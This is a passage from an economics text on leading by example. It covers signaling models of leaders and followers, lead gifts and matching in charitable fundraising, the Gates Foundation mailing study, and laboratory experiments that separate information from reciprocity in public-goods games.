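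This relies on everybody knowing everybody else's income and cost of checking. If people know only their own costs, each of the richest few may wait, hoping that another has a lower cost. Andreoni suggests that a fundraiser can shorten the wait by bringing several wealthy people together to share the cost of an evaluation. A foundation or a government can also lead. Its gift can be informative because its budget is limited and has other uses, so it too would like others to pay as much as possible.

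Andreoni argues that even if checking is cheap, the leader could not avoid making an enormous gift by paying everybody to check. The followers would refuse, because as long as they are ignorant, she has to prove the quality with her own money and they can give less. In his example, looking at the evidence costs a follower one cent while the signal costs the leader ten dollars per follower, and each follower would want at least ten dollars to look. This qualifies the prediction that a leader with good evidence will simply show it, since nobody may be willing to examine it. However, it is hard to see how followers could avoid learning something that she can put in a headline.

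Wealthy people may also lead because they enjoy giving or want their names on buildings. Andreoni shows that adding these motives to the model makes the richest person even more likely to lead, so the fact that rich people lead is poor evidence of signaling. Prestige also means that a donor with excellent news must give more to set herself apart, because public praise for a large gift reduces what a donor with mediocre news loses by bluffing.

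### Seed money and matching gifts

A lead donor can give a fixed sum, which fundraisers call seed money, or offer a match, which adds a certain amount for each dollar others give. A match should reduce crowding out, because a follower who gives less also reduces the leader's gift. Yet in several field experiments, seed money raised donations while matching did little. Krasteva and Saboury (2021), in *Informative fundraising*, try to explain this with a model in which donors can learn from the kind of gift as well as its size.

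If the lead donor is sure to know the charity's quality and there are many followers, the model predicts that good and bad charities alike will choose matching gifts. The size of her gift reveals the quality whether it is a match or seed money, so the charity can choose the form that raises more. If the lead donor has to pay to learn the quality and doesn't always do so, a good charity can no longer count on her gift to reveal its quality, and it may ask for seed money to show its confidence. A bad charity risks more by asking for seed money, because if she does check, it will get a small gift and also suffer the heavier free riding that comes with seed money.

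Krasteva and Saboury show that in an equilibrium where charities use seed money and the lead donor sometimes checks their quality, followers should expect higher quality from a charity with seed money than from one with a match. This depends on the checking, because if she never checked, a bad charity could ask for seed money as safely as a good one. The model also has equilibria in which every charity asks for a match, so it doesn't imply that seed money always means quality.

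One prediction is that new charities will seek seed money, while well-known ones, with less to prove, will prefer matches. Krasteva and Saboury mention work by Rondeau and List in which seed money was more effective in the field than in the laboratory. The laboratory participants already knew what the public good was worth to them, so they could not learn this from a lead gift. The result gives some indirect support to signaling, although a laboratory and a real appeal differ in many other ways.

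### Evidence from a telethon

The telethon mentioned earlier, whose data Silverman and colleagues published in 1984, is one of the few direct comparisons of announced and unannounced gifts. Vesterlund reports that the 20-hour program switched between three formats, every 15 minutes where possible. It raised $771 an hour with local performers and announcements of who had pledged how much, $412 with local performers and no announcements, and $312 with national performers and no announcements.

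In the last three hours, the organizers departed from the schedule and spent more time reading out pledges because they had become convinced that it worked. The difference remains without those hours. Some viewers may have delayed their calls until the next round of announcements, which would move donations from one segment to another without adding any.

Even if the announcements did raise the total, viewers probably didn't learn about the charity from them. An ordinary viewer who phones in a pledge is unlikely to have inspected the charity's accounts, and other viewers know this. Callers may just have liked hearing their own names on television. Vesterlund argues that prestige can't be the whole reason for announcing gifts during a campaign, because a charity could just as well publish the names afterwards, and because charities urge donors who would prefer anonymity to go public. These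 are good reasons to think that fundraisers expect one gift to encourage others, but they don't show that it does so by informing donors about the charity, since people who want to keep up with their neighbors also need to hear about the gifts before they give.

### Evidence from the Gates Foundation's name

A foundation with expert staff is more likely to be an informed donor. Karlan and List (2014), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, worked with TechnoServe, a medium-sized charity that helps farmers and small businesses in poor countries. In January 2010 the charity wrote to 61,483 people who had given to other charities but never to TechnoServe. Every letter offered a match of two dollars for each dollar given. A randomly chosen half of the letters named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the match, and the rest mentioned only an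 anonymous donor.

| | Anonymous donor | Gates Foundation named |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 30,743 | 30,740 |
| Donations before the match expired | 266 | 338 |
| Raised per letter | $0.29 | $0.41 |
| Average donation | $33.69 | $37.59 |

The name increased the money raised per letter by about 42 percent, mainly because more people gave. The difference in the average donation could easily be due to chance.

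Karlan and List give two reasons for thinking that the name conveyed quality. The first is that it added about 27 cents per letter among people whose addresses came from two charities that fight poverty. Among the rest it added 7 cents, which is not distinguishable from zero. In a separate survey of 1,000 Americans, 43 percent of those who had given to international poverty charities were familiar with the causes the foundation supports, compared with 28 percent of the others. People who know what the foundation does have more reason to trust its choice of charity.

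But they may also admire it more, or care more about the work it shares with TechnoServe. The two poverty charities had received Gates money and the other charities on the list had not, so the comparison can't separate knowledge of poverty work from a liking for whatever the foundation supports.

The second reason is that the effect lasted. After the match expired, people who had seen the name made about 0.6 gifts per hundred letters, compared with 0.4 among those who had not. Karlan and List argue that a wish to imitate Bill and Melinda Gates would have worn off, while a belief that TechnoServe is a good charity would not. They acknowledge that this is conjecture and that people who have given once are often more willing to give again for reasons unrelated to the charity's quality.

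A second mailing went to 52,988 previous donors and compared a Gates match with no match. The match raised the response rate from 0.5 to 0.9 percent and the money per letter from $0.15 to $0.28. This makes it less likely that the first result arose only because the word "anonymous" put people off. It is weaker evidence about the role of information, because these letters both offered a match and named the foundation, and previous donors already knew something about TechnoServe. *Testing consumer theory* describes a way to avoid the first of these problems. In a 2006 appeal by the Bavarian State Opera, even the letters without a match mentioned a lead gift of €60,000, so any information about quality reached every recipient.

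The final version of the study supports its main mailing with two other fundraising experiments and a survey experiment. Karlan and List say in the abstract that the results are consistent with a quality signal but that they have not ruled out other mechanisms, which seems right. The mailings are better evidence than the telethon that a leader's gift conveys information, because the foundation could plausibly have known more than the recipients and its name had the most effect on people who could recognize this.

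### A trusted name or a costly gift

The mailings don't show whether the foundation's sacrifice contributed to the result. Both versions of the letter offered the same match and differed only in whether they identified the donor. The match was in any case a small cost for a foundation of that size. Karlan and List ask whether the foundation could achieve as much by publicly naming the charities it thinks best. If so, its name works like the auditor's certificate in Hermalin's team, and the amount it gives doesn't matter.

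Testing the theory of costly signals requires varying the size of the lead gift. List and Lucking-Reiley did this in a university's capital campaign and, as Karlan and List report, found that people gave more when the announced seed money was larger. This result is consistent with larger gifts being more convincing, but also with donors worrying that the project will fail for lack of money. Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund discuss the second explanation, which Andreoni proposed in 1998, in *Seeds to Succeed*. When a project has a fixed cost, everyone may hold back for fear that the total will fall short, and seed money can remove that fear even if they all know exactly what the project is worth.

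The same difficulty affects *Mind the Gap* (2015), which looks for signaling in data from crowdfunding platforms. It identifies points at which seed contributions give way to later ones, and interprets an increase in giving after such a point as a sign that people value the project more. Giving could also increase because a project that has collected a lot of money is closer to its target. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to vary the lead gift for a project that can use any amount of money, and compare donors who know its quality with donors who don't.

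## Checking what followers can read from the contribution

In Hermalin's model, followers can work out θ exactly because the leader can choose any effort, they all see it, and they have no other evidence. Outside the model, a country may only be able to sign a treaty or stay out. Two donors may give amounts that support different conclusions, or a follower may have looked into the project himself. What people can infer from a contribution then depends on the choices the leader had and on what they already know.

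### When the leader can only take part or stay out

Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin (2007), in *Leadership and Information*, study a team in which everyone has a reason to free ride and only the leader knows what the project is worth. Each member either takes part or doesn't, so the leader's participation shows that the project is good enough for her to join, but not how good it is. They find that the team can do better when followers learn only this than when they have full information.

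The earlier game, in which two players have one unit each, shows how. Let *m* be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2. If both players knew *m*, they would free ride and contribute nothing to the project whenever it was between 0.5 and 1.

Now let only the leader know *m*, and suppose the follower copies her. She ends up with 2*m* if she contributes and 1 if she doesn't, so she contributes whenever *m* is above 0.5, which is exactly when both of them should. A follower who sees her contribute knows only that *m* is between 0.5 and 2. The average over that range is 1.25, so he expects his unit to return more than 1, and he does want to copy her.

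If *m* is 0.8, for example, each player ends up with 1.6. If the follower had known the exact value, neither player would have contributed, and each would have ended up with 1. The follower contributes only because he can't tell a project worth 0.8 from one worth 1.8. Komai (2007) explains in *Leading the Ignorant* that followers in this position lack the information they need to defect profitably.

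A follower is willing to copy the leader only if the average value of all the projects she would join exceeds what he gets by keeping his unit. Komai and Stegeman (2010) find in *Leadership based on asymmetric information* that a leader is more likely to lack this kind of credibility in a large organization. In a group of *N* people who all copy her, the leader's one unit brings in *N* units, so she joins whenever *m* is above 1/*N*. If the highest possible value is 1.8, the average project she joins is worth 1.15 in a group of two but only 0.95 in a group of ten, so followers in the larger group would lose by always copying her.

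According to Komai and Stegeman, followers then ignore the leader, and the results are very inefficient. The example with ten people also has a milder outcome, in which each follower copies the leader with probability 4/9. She can no longer count on everyone, so she joins only when *m* is above 0.2. The projects she joins are then worth 1 on average, which is just enough to keep the followers willing to copy her.

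A more reluctant leader can solve the problem. If the leader of the ten has a better use for her unit, worth 3 to her, she joins only when *m* is above 0.3. The average then rises to 1.05, and the followers can safely copy her. However, she also passes up projects with *m* between 0.12 and 0.3, which would have benefited the group as a whole. *An Economic Theory of Leadership* (Komai, 2003) concludes that a group should sometimes promote its less cooperative members, meaning those who are lazy or busy. Appointing several informed leaders has a similar effect, since each draws in fewer people and so has less reason to join a poor project.

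A leader who gains more than her followers causes the opposite problem. In the group of two with values up to 2, if each contributed unit pays her 2*m* and the follower *m*, she joins whenever *m* is above 0.25. The average project she joins is worth 1.125, so the follower is still right to copy her, but he loses when *m* is between 0.25 and 0.5. Komai's 2007 article gives the Iraq war as an example of a public that lacked information and followed a leader who did not represent its interests.

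Vagueness can also arise when people are free to give any amount. In that article's own model, followers see whether the leader endorses a project but not how much she gives to it. Everyone eventually learns the project's value, and she loses reputation if she has endorsed a poor one. She therefore endorses a project only if its value is above a threshold, where the value multiplied by each follower's contribution equals her loss of reputation per follower. Komai proves that this threshold is always lower than the value at which fully informed people would start to give, so endorsement brings in contributions for more projects than full information would. But people don't necessarily give more to each project, because they may hold back on an excellent one if they know only that it is good enough.

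With a yes-or-no contribution, it helps to ask what the worst project is that this leader would still have joined. If she joins, followers can rule out anything worse, but they can't tell whether the project only just met her standard or is excellent.

### When more than one person leads

With several leaders, a follower has to combine what he infers from each. Zhou compares the arrangement already described, in which one worker leads and two follow, with the other arrangements possible for three workers.

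The three could instead work in a chain, where the second worker sees only the leader's effort and the third sees only the second's. The third has nobody to convince and gives θ/3. The second has one follower, so he exaggerates a little and gives 0.54θ. The leader gives 0.73θ, because she gains more by convincing the second worker than by convincing an ordinary follower, since he responds more strongly to good news and passes it on.

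| Arrangement | Efforts, as multiples of θ | Total welfare, as a multiple of θ² |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody knows θ | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.83 |
| One leader, two followers | 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Chain | 0.73, 0.54, 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Two leaders, lowest efforts | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Two leaders, highest efforts | 0.54, 0.54, 0.33 | 1.07 |

No worker is worse off in the chain than with a single leader, and the leader earns about 4.8/18 θ² instead of 4/18 θ². But the chain works only if the last worker can't see what the first one does. If he could, he would already know θ, and the second worker would have no reason to exaggerate. Zhou suggests that a charity could raise more by asking donors one after another without revealing the whole history of gifts. But his model has no crowding out, so the advice may not hold for real charities.

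The last worker also has to know his place in the chain to interpret an effort correctly. If he mistook the second worker for a lone leader with two followers, he would divide an effort of 0.54θ by two thirds and conclude that the value was only 0.81θ.

Suppose next that two workers both know θ and act at the same time, and the third sees both efforts. If the two efforts imply the same value of θ, he can believe it. If they imply different values, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what he should conclude, because this never happens in equilibrium. Yet each leader's effort depends on what she thinks he would conclude in that case.

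Zhou assumes that the follower is pessimistic and believes the lower of the two values. A leader who works harder than the other therefore doesn't raise the follower's estimate, while one who works less lowers it, and the follower then works less too. This gives each leader a reason to match the other, which they can do at any effort from 0.33θ to 0.54θ each. Below that range, a leader would want to work harder just for her share of the output, and above it, she would rather work less even though the follower will do the same.

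If the follower believed the higher value instead, no separating equilibrium would exist, because each leader would either leave the other to convince the follower or try to raise the follower's estimate on her own. If the follower averaged the two values, a similar calculation gives a single answer, with each leader giving about 0.46θ. So the same pair of contributions can imply quite different values of θ, depending on how followers are expected to treat a disagreement.

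At the bottom of the pessimistic range, the leaders reveal θ exactly while working no harder than they would if it were public, because neither can exaggerate alone and so neither needs to do extra work to be believed. This no longer holds if they can agree in advance to exaggerate together, since each would gain from the follower's extra work. An observer who sees two companies or two donors make matching contributions should therefore find out whether they decided independently, and what followers would have thought if only one had contributed.

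### When followers have evidence of their own

A follower who has studied the project himself can compare the leader's act with his own evidence. *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2023) shows that when followers depend on each other, having such evidence can make leadership less reliable, although one would expect it to make leadership safer.

In their game, a leader and at least two followers each decide whether to act, for instance by investing in a new project or attacking a regime. Anyone who stays out gets 0. Anyone who acts gets

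θ + (the share of the other players who act) − 1.

If everybody acts, each gets θ, so they should all act whenever θ is above 0. But when θ is 0.2, anyone who acts alone loses 0.8. The leader knows θ exactly and goes first. Each follower sees what she did and has a private estimate of θ, which may be too high or too low.

Suppose there are two followers, the leader has acted, and one follower's estimate is 0.2. He knows θ is above 0, because otherwise the leader would have stayed out. If he acts, he gets θ if the other follower also acts and θ − 0.5 if not. He suspects that the other follower will act only on an estimate above 0.2.

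If the estimates are poor, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the follower's own evidence leaves a real chance that θ is negative. The leader's act rules this out and raises the follower's best guess from 0.2 to 0.48. It also makes him think the other follower's estimate is probably higher than his own. He expects to gain about 0.32 by acting, so he acts.

If the standard deviation is only 0.05, the follower was already almost certain that θ was positive. He learns almost nothing from the leader's act, and his best guess stays at 0.2. The other follower's estimate is as likely to be below his own as above it, so he sees an even chance of losing the 0.5 that depends on the other. He expects to lose 0.05 by acting, so he stays out. If the other follower reasons the same way, both stay out even though each is nearly sure that they would gain by acting together. A leader who fears this may not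 act either. Kyriazis and Lou call this an information trap.

For two followers, Kyriazis and Lou's condition puts the dividing line at a standard deviation of about 0.17, and the line rises with the number of followers. When followers' estimates are noisier than that, their only reasonable choice is to copy the leader. When the estimates are more precise, holding back is also reasonable. They also show that there is always exactly one equilibrium in which each player acts above some cutoff, and in that equilibrium everybody follows the leader. An analyst therefore can't rule out the trap, but the model gives no reason to expect it every time.

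Their game has no free riding, because someone who stays out gets nothing from what the others do. The followers would all like to join and are only afraid that the rest won't. In a public goods game, a follower's own evidence can more directly stop him from following the leader. In the yes-or-no game, a follower who privately knows that *m* is 0.8 will keep his unit even if he is certain that the leader has contributed hers.

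The leader's evidence may be imperfect too. Kyriazis and Lou allow for this and find that the best outcome is assured only if she is far better informed than her followers. Even an imprecise leader does no harm in their model compared with everyone acting at once. But she can do harm in a culture that pressures followers to imitate her. Matsuno (2025) models such a culture in *Conformity and Leadership in Organizations* and finds that conformity helps followers coordinate but can suppress their own initiative. In the 2024 version of the paper, the harm arises in organizations whose leader is not well informed.

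When several people have evidence and nobody has appointed a leader, the decision to go first can itself be informative. Abe, Kobayashi and Suehiro (2010), in *Experiments on the Emergence of Leadership in Teams*, observed that the member who expected the team to be more productive led and the other followed. The pattern did not appear when they removed the uncertainty, or when they changed the payoffs to resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does.

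One should check what the followers already knew before crediting a leader with informing them. If they knew a lot and still hesitated, they may have been worried about what the others would do, and another sacrifice by the same leader may not reassure them.

### When the leader will lead again

A leader who expects to work with the same people many times has a reputation to lose, so she might be able to tell them a project's value instead of proving it. In *Leading for the long term*, Hermalin (2007) extends his theory to a team that works together indefinitely. The earlier example with three workers and values of 1 and 2 can illustrate how much a reputation might achieve, if each project is equally likely to have either value and the followers learn its true value once it is finished.

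As long as the followers trust her, the leader announces θ and everyone gives θ/3. She then earns 12.5/18 per project on average. If she announces 2 when the value is 1, she gains 4/18 once. If the followers then never believe her announcements again and she has to convince them by effort, her average falls to 12/18, so she loses only 0.5/18 on each later project. She loses more than she gains from the lie only if she expects at least eight more projects, that is, if the chance of another one is always at least 8 in 9.

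This requirement is demanding because the leader can still lead by example when nobody believes her, which makes her word less trustworthy. If she could not signal by effort and the followers had to rely on the average value, she would lose 1/18 on each later project and would need to expect only four more.

Concern for her reputation is less likely to keep a leader honest about an exceptional project. If everything about the current project were ten times as large while later ones stayed the same, she would gain 40/18 by lying about it and would need to expect eighty more projects for honesty to be worthwhile. A record of honesty in ordinary matters is therefore weak evidence that she is telling the truth when she has far more at stake than usual, which is when a costly act is most useful.

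The relationship may also end before the followers have learned enough. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games that a player's actions can end early and permanently. The expected number of rounds may then be too small for anyone to build a reputation, and without strong assumptions about how the game can end, the theory predicts very little. For example, a leader whose bluff could bankrupt the team might never play another round with the followers she misled.

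The calculation above also assumes that followers eventually find out what each project was worth. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) examines the harder case in which they can see the leader's past acts but not the private information behind them. She can still secure the benefits of a reputation under certain conditions. If better news makes a larger act worth more to her, the condition is that the policy she wants to be known for calls for larger acts when her news is better.

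The two-value example suggests why this can work. If a leader has announced "2" about half the time, her followers can't check whether she did so on the right occasions. But being believed is worth twice as much to her when the value is 2 as when it is 1. If she would lose their trust by announcing "2" more often, she will want to save it for the good projects. Followers can then learn something by counting how often she announces it.

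If somebody proposes relying on a leader's reputation instead of a sacrifice, it is useful to ask how often she has admitted that a project was poor and how much future business she would lose if this announcement turned out to be false.

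## Testing for signaling by varying who knows the value and who sees the leader

Followers may copy a leader out of reciprocity or a wish for equal shares, so we can't tell from the copying alone whether they have learned anything from her. An experimenter can test for this learning by varying whether the follower knows the project's value and whether he sees what the leader did.

Suppose only the leader knows the value, and contributions are higher when the follower can see her choice than when he can't. The experimenter then repeats the comparison with followers who also know the value and so have nothing to learn from her. If seeing her choice raises their contributions just as much, information probably didn't cause the original increase. If it raises them only a little, that smaller increase is a rough estimate of the effect of reciprocity and similar motives.

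In *Why Announce Leadership Contributions?*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2001) set out this reasoning and reported an experiment based on it. The published version is Potters et al. (2007).

### Four versions of one game

The two players have one unit each, as in the earlier examples, but *m* is now 0, 0.75 or 1.5, each equally likely. The pair does best if both contribute when *m* is 0.75 or 1.5 and neither contributes when it is 0.

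If both players know *m*, it should make no difference whether the follower sees the leader's choice, because he does better to keep his unit whenever *m* is below 1, whatever she does. Both contribute when *m* is 1.5 and free ride when it is 0.75.

If only the leader knows *m* and the follower can't see her choice, he can rely only on its average, 0.75. He would lose 0.25 on average by contributing, so he keeps his unit. She still contributes only when *m* is 1.5.

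Now suppose he can see her choice. At 1.5 she contributes regardless of what he does, because she gets back more than she puts in. At 0 she keeps her unit, because contributing would leave her with nothing even if he copied her. We still need to work out what she does at 0.75.

If she contributes at both 0.75 and 1.5, he can infer from her contribution that *m* is not 0 and that the other two values are equally likely. His expectation of *m* rises from 0.75 to (0.75 + 1.5)/2 = 1.125, which is more than 1, so he copies her. If she contributed only at 1.5, he would infer that *m* is 1.5 and copy her too. If she keeps her unit, *m* is at most 0.75, so he keeps his. Since he copies her either way, at 0.75 she ends up with 1.5 if she contributes and 1 if she doesn't, so she contributes.

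| | *m* = 0 | *m* = 0.75 | *m* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know *m*, whether or not the follower sees the leader | Nobody contributes | Nobody contributes | Both contribute |
| Only the leader knows *m*, follower can't see her | Nobody contributes | Nobody contributes | Only the leader contributes |
| Only the leader knows *m*, follower sees her | Nobody contributes | Both contribute | Both contribute |

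The last row is the only equilibrium of that version. The leader is certain to contribute at 1.5 and to keep her unit at 0, so both acts occur in equilibrium and the follower can't hold perverse beliefs about an act that nobody takes. As in the earlier yes-or-no game, he sometimes gives a unit he would have kept had he known the value, which here happens when the value is 0.75.

The mild dislike of being ahead described earlier changes the prediction for the version in which both know *m*. Two players with this dislike will both contribute at 0.75 if the follower can see the leader. If he can't, they may both contribute, but they may also both hold back because neither trusts the other to give. So if this motive were common, letting the follower see the leader should raise contributions at 0.75 even though he has nothing to learn from her.

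The value 0.75 is also the average *m* that an uninformed follower expects before seeing the leader's contribution. An uninformed follower who infers nothing from that contribution therefore expects to lose 0.25 by copying it, the same amount that a follower who knows *m* is 0.75 loses. If followers copied only to be kind or fair, the two should copy about equally often.

### How the experiment ran

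The participants were 192 undergraduates at the University of Nottingham, 12 in each of 16 sessions. Each version of the game had four sessions, and nobody attended more than one. Students who drew a heart from a deck of cards were leaders for the whole session, and those who drew a spade were followers. The instructions called them first and second movers, labeled the choices A and B, and did not mention leadership or giving. Option A paid 40 pence to the person who chose it. Option B paid 0, 30 or 60 pence to each member of the pair.

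Each session lasted 18 rounds, with new random pairs in every round. No two students met twice in a row or more than three times in all, and they never learned who their partners were. A follower therefore had little reason to please a leader for a later reward. The leader always chose first, even when the follower couldn't see her choice, so the versions differed only in what the follower knew.

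An experimenter read the instructions aloud so that all the students would know what the others knew, and everyone had to answer a quiz on the payoffs correctly before the game began. After each round, both players saw the value, the two choices and their earnings. Every session used the same sequence of values, in which 34 of the 108 pairings had an *m* of 0, 39 had 0.75 and 35 had 1.5. The students earned £11.52 on average for less than an hour.

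### When only the leader knew the value

Pairs contributed an average of 117 units per session when the follower could see the leader, about 50 percent more than the 77 they contributed when he couldn't. They could have contributed at most 216, and a total of 148 would have been best for them.

The leaders changed their behavior where the theory predicts they would. When the value was 0.75, they contributed 75 percent of the time if the follower could see them and 15 percent if he couldn't. They almost never contributed when the value was 0 and almost always did when it was 1.5, whether or not the follower could see them.

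Followers who could see the leader copied 80.6 percent of contributions and 92.2 percent of refusals. Compared with followers who couldn't see her, they contributed less often when the value was 0, where a contributed unit is wasted, and more often at the other two values. At 0.75, for example, they contributed 64 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for followers who couldn't see her. Copying also earned them more. After a leader's contribution, followers earned an average of 91.0 pence if they contributed and 85.9 if they didn't. After a refusal, they earned 40 pence if they kept their unit and 12.9 if they contributed.

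Leaders and followers both earned more when the follower could see the leader. Together they earned 91 percent of the possible maximum, compared with 78 percent when the follower couldn't see the leader. The gain was smaller than predicted, partly because followers who couldn't see the leader contributed about a third of the time, when in theory they never should. Each of these contributions cost the follower 10 pence on average and brought the leader 30.

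Students in the same session affect each other's behavior, so Potters and colleagues count each session as a single observation. That leaves only four sessions in which followers could see the leader and four in which they couldn't, but total contributions were higher in each of the first four than in any of the other four. If seeing the leader made no difference, there would be a 1 in 70 chance of this result.

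The students also needed very little practice. In the first round, leaders contributed 75 percent of the time at 0.75, and followers copied 69 percent of contributions. In a 1997 experiment by Cooper, Garvin and Kagel, where a firm's price can signal to a possible competitor whether to enter the market, players at first ignored their influence on each other and learned to signal only with repetition. Experience at 1.5, where leaders always gain by contributing and can then see what followers do, doesn't seem to explain why the Nottingham leaders learned so quickly. When leaders faced the value 0.75 for the first time, those who had already seen a follower copy them contributed 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for those who hadn't.

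### How much copying a leader needs

At 0.75, a leader pays 40 pence to contribute and gets 30 back, so she loses 10 pence if the follower does what he would have done anyway. If her contribution makes him contribute too, she receives another 30. She therefore breaks even when it raises his chance of contributing by

10/30 = 1/3.

For other values between 0.5 and 1, the same calculation gives a required increase of (1 − *m*)/*m* in his chance of contributing. At 0.6, her contribution would have to raise that chance by about 67 percentage points. Close to 0.5, where the project is only just worth doing, she would have to be almost certain that he would contribute if she did and keep his unit if she didn't.

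Uninformed followers contributed 7.8 percent of the time when the leader refused to contribute and 80.6 percent of the time when she contributed. The increase of 72.8 percentage points is more than twice what a leader needed to profit from contributing when the value was 0.75. On average, she gained 0.728 × 30 − 10, or about 12 pence, by contributing.

### When both players knew the value

Followers who knew that the value was 0.75 matched a third of the leaders' contributions and never contributed after a refusal. This is clear evidence of reciprocity or something like it, since each follower who matched the leader gave up 10 pence to do so. Potters and colleagues report that Clark and Sefton found nearly the same thing in a similar game with an *m* of 0.8, where followers contributed after 37 percent of contributions and 3 percent of refusals.

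However, a leader only breaks even when the response is one third, because the extra 30 pence she receives a third of the time just covers her loss of 10. If she cares only about her average earnings, she is indifferent between contributing and not contributing. Leaders contributed somewhat more often at 0.75 when the follower could see them, 27 percent of the time instead of 16, but this increase is small compared with the rise from 15 to 75 percent when only leaders knew the value.

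Followers contributed less when they could see the leader. At 0.75, their contribution rate fell from 27 percent to 9 percent. Followers who couldn't see her sometimes contributed without knowing whether she had, but those who could see her contributed only after she had, and then only a third of the time.

| | Only leader knows *m*, follower can't see her | Only leader knows *m*, follower sees her | Both know *m*, follower can't see her | Both know *m*, follower sees her |
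|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' contribution rate at 0.75 | 15% | 75% | 16% | 27% |
| Followers' contribution rate at 0.75 | 29% | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Units contributed per session | 77 | 117 | 87 | 81 |
| Units predicted | 35 | 148 | 70 | 70 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 78% | 91% | 91% | 90% |

Seeing the leader therefore added about 40 units per session when the follower didn't know the value. When he did know it, the total was about 6 units lower if he saw the leader, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and earnings hardly changed. Kindness and a sense of fairness clearly affected some followers, but they can't explain the increase among those who didn't know the value.

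The students also understood the game well. When both players knew that the value was 0, they made only 6 contributions in 544 decisions. When the value was 1.5, ten leaders kept their units although their followers could see their choice, and four of the ten followers then kept theirs too. Each of these four could have earned 20 pence more by contributing, but the leader would then have earned 60 pence more and moved ahead of the follower. So some followers will give up money to avoid falling behind a leader who hasn't contributed.

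The last row of the table is less favorable to leading by example. In theory, pairs should earn more when the follower sees the leader's choice but doesn't know the value, because he then contributes at 0.75 as well as at 1.5. In the experiment, these pairs contributed 45 percent more than pairs in which the follower both saw the leader and knew the value, but earned almost the same. According to the 2001 working paper, this is because uninformed followers contributed only 76 percent of the time at 1.5, while informed ones contributed 97 percent. A unit contributed at 1.5 earns the pair a net 80 pence, and one contributed at 0.75 only 20, so each missing contribution at 1.5 cancels the gain from four extra ones at 0.75. Leading by example made up for the followers' not knowing the value, but it didn't reduce free riding enough to raise earnings above those with public information.

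### What a contribution does besides inform

An uninformed follower who understands what the leader's contribution means expects to gain only (30 + 60)/2 − 40 = 5 pence by copying it. He also knows that if he keeps his unit, he will end up 40 pence ahead of her, so even a slight sense of fairness gives him a second reason to copy her. Potters and colleagues suggest that such feelings may have made the signaling outcome more attractive. The experiment shows that most followers wouldn't have copied the leader if they had nothing to learn from her, but not that four fifths of them would have copied her for the 5 pence alone.

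A later experiment at Tilburg University, reported in *Lying About What You Know or About What You Do?* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2013), helps to separate the two reasons. It used the same three values, but a contribution was worth twice as much to the other player as to the person who made it. It again compared leaders the follower could see with leaders he couldn't. In the second half of the experiment, leaders who knew the value was 0.75 contributed 81 percent of the time when the follower could see them and 13 percent when he couldn't, and followers copied 88 percent of the contributions they saw. Earnings were 89 percent of the maximum when followers could see the leader, compared with 73 percent when they couldn't.

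The Tilburg result confirms the effect of seeing an informed leader, although Potters worked on both experiments and the Tilburg leaders had an easier decision. A leader at 0.75 lost 10 points by contributing and gained 60 if the follower copied her, so she broke even if contributing led just one follower in six to copy her. The Tilburg leaders also changed their behavior considerably in the first ten rounds, so the immediate success at Nottingham looks less typical. The Tilburg experiment had no version in which both players knew the value, so comparing seen and unseen leaders can't by itself rule out reciprocity.

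In two further treatments, the follower couldn't see the leader's contribution but received a message from her. The message can be informative because when the value is 0, the leader gains nothing from the follower's contribution and so has no reason to deceive him. These treatments show how much followers contribute when they receive roughly the same information without seeing the leader make a sacrifice.

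| What the follower saw | Chance that *m* was 0 | Average gain from contributing | Followers who contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader contributed | 2% | 4 points | 88% |
| A message that *m* was 1.5 | 6% | 3 points | 61% |
| A message that the leader was contributing | 7% | 2 points | 53% |

In all three cases, the other two values were about equally likely, so the follower learned almost as much from a message as from a contribution and had nearly as much to gain by contributing. But he contributed much less often after a message. Followers who received no message and couldn't see the leader contributed 39 percent of the time, so the messages had some effect. Pairs with messages still didn't earn significantly more than pairs without them.

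Serra-Garcia and colleagues offer two explanations. Followers may dislike responding to a probable lie, since leaders who knew the value was 0.75 said it was 1.5 three quarters of the time. Or they may fear ending up with less than a leader who has kept her own unit, which can't happen when they copy a contribution they have seen. Either way, information seems to explain only part of the copying. A visible contribution also assures the follower that the leader isn't asking him to do something she has avoided herself.

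### Letting the players decide whether the follower sees the leader

In these experiments, the experimenter decides whether the follower can see the leader. In *After you*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) let the players decide. Before the leader learned *m*, both players voted on whether to show her choice to the follower, and he saw it only if both voted in favor. In theory, the leader would earn 73 pence per round on average if he saw it and 46 if he didn't, while the follower would earn 73 if he saw it and 59 if he didn't. Both should therefore vote in favor. Both voting against is also an equilibrium, but only because neither player can change the outcome by switching their vote alone.

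The players agreed to show the leader's choice in 81 percent of 432 pairings. Followers voted in favor 99 percent of the time and leaders 82 percent of the time, so when the choice was hidden, it was usually because the leader had objected. She could not have been trying to conceal bad news, since she had no news yet when she voted. Potters and colleagues suggest that people are used to situations where they benefit from watching others and hiding their own actions. Experience may also have mattered. In the second half, 11 of the 24 leaders voted at least once to hide their choice. Followers had copied 79 percent of these leaders' contributions in the first half, compared with 87 percent for the other 13.

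The next table compares the voting sessions with sessions in which the experimenter decided. It gives the number of units, out of a possible two, that a pair contributed in a round.

| | Follower sees the leader | Follower can't see her |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter decides | 1.09 | 0.71 |
| Players vote | 1.15 | 0.46 |

The difference is much larger in the voting sessions, but this doesn't mean that leadership has more effect when people choose it. Pairs who disagreed were different from the others, and the disagreement itself may have affected them. After a failed vote, leaders at 1.5 contributed only 69 percent of the time, although contributing would have earned them 20 pence more. Leaders whose choices were hidden by the experimenter contributed 98 percent of the time at that value. Similarly, if volunteers outside the laboratory do better with a visible leader than groups that couldn't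 agree on one, some of the difference probably comes from the kind of people in each group.

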